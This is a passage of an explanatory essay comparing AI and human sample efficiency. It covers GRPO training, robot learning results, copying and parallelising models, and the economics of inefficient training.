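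The model then practises each task far more often than a student would. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common method called GRPO has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts. It marks them all and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each success gets an advantage of 3, and each failure gets −0.33. Training makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely.

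If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has about a 90% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts. As Patel explains, experts therefore have to provide examples first, to raise the success rate enough for practice to work. A student who gets a problem wrong can learn from the failure by reading the solution, seeing which step failed and trying again. But GRPO in this simple form penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally.

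Patel's numbers show what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company wants its product to work for every customer's documents, and hundreds of experts supply variety as well as quantity. To find the minimum, somebody would have to train the same model with 1, 10 and 100 experts and compare the results on new tasks. Companies rarely disclose what they buy, so an outsider watching a model polish a document can't tell whether it has generalised from other work or was trained on thousands of similar files.

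Sutskever argues that people may have a better learning method than machines, not just more inherited knowledge. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so a fast start at these could come from an inherited prior. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, so if people also learn them reliably and from little data, a better learning method may be the reason. The argument is plausible but has a gap, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. Reading is only a few thousand years old, but it relies on vision and speech. Adults who learn to program have also spent a decade or more at school, and somebody who skipped school would probably not learn nearly as fast.

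### Operating a robot

People's advantage is easiest to see in physical skills. Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not enabled robots to do complex, open-ended jobs by themselves. The hardware is the same in both cases, so much of what the robot lacks is the operator's ability to control it.

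But the operator has already had a lot of practice with their own body. Twenty years at 15 waking hours a day is about 110,000 hours of seeing, reaching and walking. A million hours of demonstrations is only nine times as much, a far smaller gap than the one in words. The comparison is crude, because people spend much of the day sitting still, while a demonstration consists entirely of useful movement. Still, it suggests that the amount of data matters less here than what a learner gets out of it.

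Robots have also begun to adapt faster. In November 2025, Sutskever thought that robots in the real world were very far from learning new skills as quickly as people. The following July, Google DeepMind released a family of models that could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives their success rates as 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb, 36 per cent for screwing one in, 44 per cent for tying a rubbish bag and 32 per cent for a task with a dustpan. Most adults who can unscrew a bulb can also screw one in, so this unevenness is unlike human skill, although threading a screw is harder for a hand with a poor sense of touch.

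Google DeepMind announced the next version in November, in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The model turns camera images and instructions into movements. At two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One model kept track of the work and another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

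This is a useful job on a real production line, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, notes that the company did not disclose how many trials there were, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded 24 times in 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. The company also chose the task and decided when to announce the result. A factory worker could learn to sort brackets in a morning, but nobody can compare the robot's learning with that without knowing how much practice it had. A clearer test would give people and a model the same unfamiliar robot in a simulator, with the same commands and number of attempts.

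### Ten thousand copies

Machines can learn from far more text than a person could ever read. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 300,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 15 hours a day. A model can therefore connect subjects that no single person has studied together, however inefficiently it learned each of them.

A machine also has to learn a skill only once, whereas every surgeon who replaces a retiring one has to start from the basics. A trained network is a file that can be copied without losing any of its skill. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy the 800 gigabytes of DeepSeek's larger model in about eleven minutes. A company can also transfer skills to a different network by training it on the answers of a rival's model. Patel thinks this is why open models have stayed only about four months behind the best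 closed ones.

Copying a model spreads its mistakes as well as its skills. When Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, everyone who used that version got a model with the same habit. A hundred programmers trained by different people would be unlikely to share the same bad habit, and they could catch one another's errors.

Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of a model could work in different jobs and combine everything they learned into one model, which human minds can't do. Composer is a modest start, since it uses reactions from many users to update one set of weights, but only for a single kind of work. Combining what a thousand copies had learned in a thousand occupations would be a much harder test of continual learning.

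Copies can also work on the same problem at once. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model on an unsolved mathematics problem for 100 hours, the copies do a million hours of work. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to work that long.

Numbers help most when success is rare but easy to recognise. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the key step, a single mathematician will probably never find it, but the chance that all of 10,000 independent attempts miss it is

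0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

Copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so their attempts aren't independent and the real advantage is smaller. The method also needs a reliable way to discard failures. A proof checker does this in mathematics, but 10,000 proposals for a new drug would each need a trial.

If the copies solved the problem, that would show how much a model can achieve with fixed weights and enough parallel work. It would be poor evidence about learning from few examples, because outsiders wouldn't know how much similar mathematics the model had trained on, and the company might have picked a problem that suited the model.

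### When inefficient learning pays

The ability to copy a model also makes inefficient training affordable. If training costs T and the learner then does n pieces of work, training adds T/n to the cost of each piece. Suppose a specialist handles 50,000 cases in a career and a model handles 5 billion. The model's training can then cost 100,000 times as much as the specialist's and still add the same amount to the cost of each case. With these invented figures, the larger number of cases roughly makes up for the inefficiency that the gap in words suggests.

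The calculation depends on the work being common. If a factory has an unusual machine that needs adjusting 200 times a year, a million dollars' worth of expert examples would add $5,000 to the cost of each adjustment in the first year. Teaching a technician might take a week. Low sample efficiency matters most in work that is rare, local or always changing, because nobody can spread the cost of the examples over many uses. Patel thinks software engineering has enough unfamiliar problems that he would bet on demand for human engineers being higher in 2028 than in June 2026.

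Commercial success is a weak guide to how well models learn, because companies train them for tasks with many paying customers and plenty of data. A skill that would cost too much to teach never becomes a product, so among products we see few of the cases in which models' need for data holds them back.

According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a better learning method. Forethought considers this feasible because learning methods carry over to new subjects far better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is little use at Go. A method that learned from as little data as a person does would have to be discovered only once, and rare skills would then become easy to teach. However, the automated researchers would themselves be models that learn inefficiently.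 Models are good at today's techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and nothing would yet have been written about a technique that a model had just invented. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, since models could write the missing examples themselves, though this would take some computing power.
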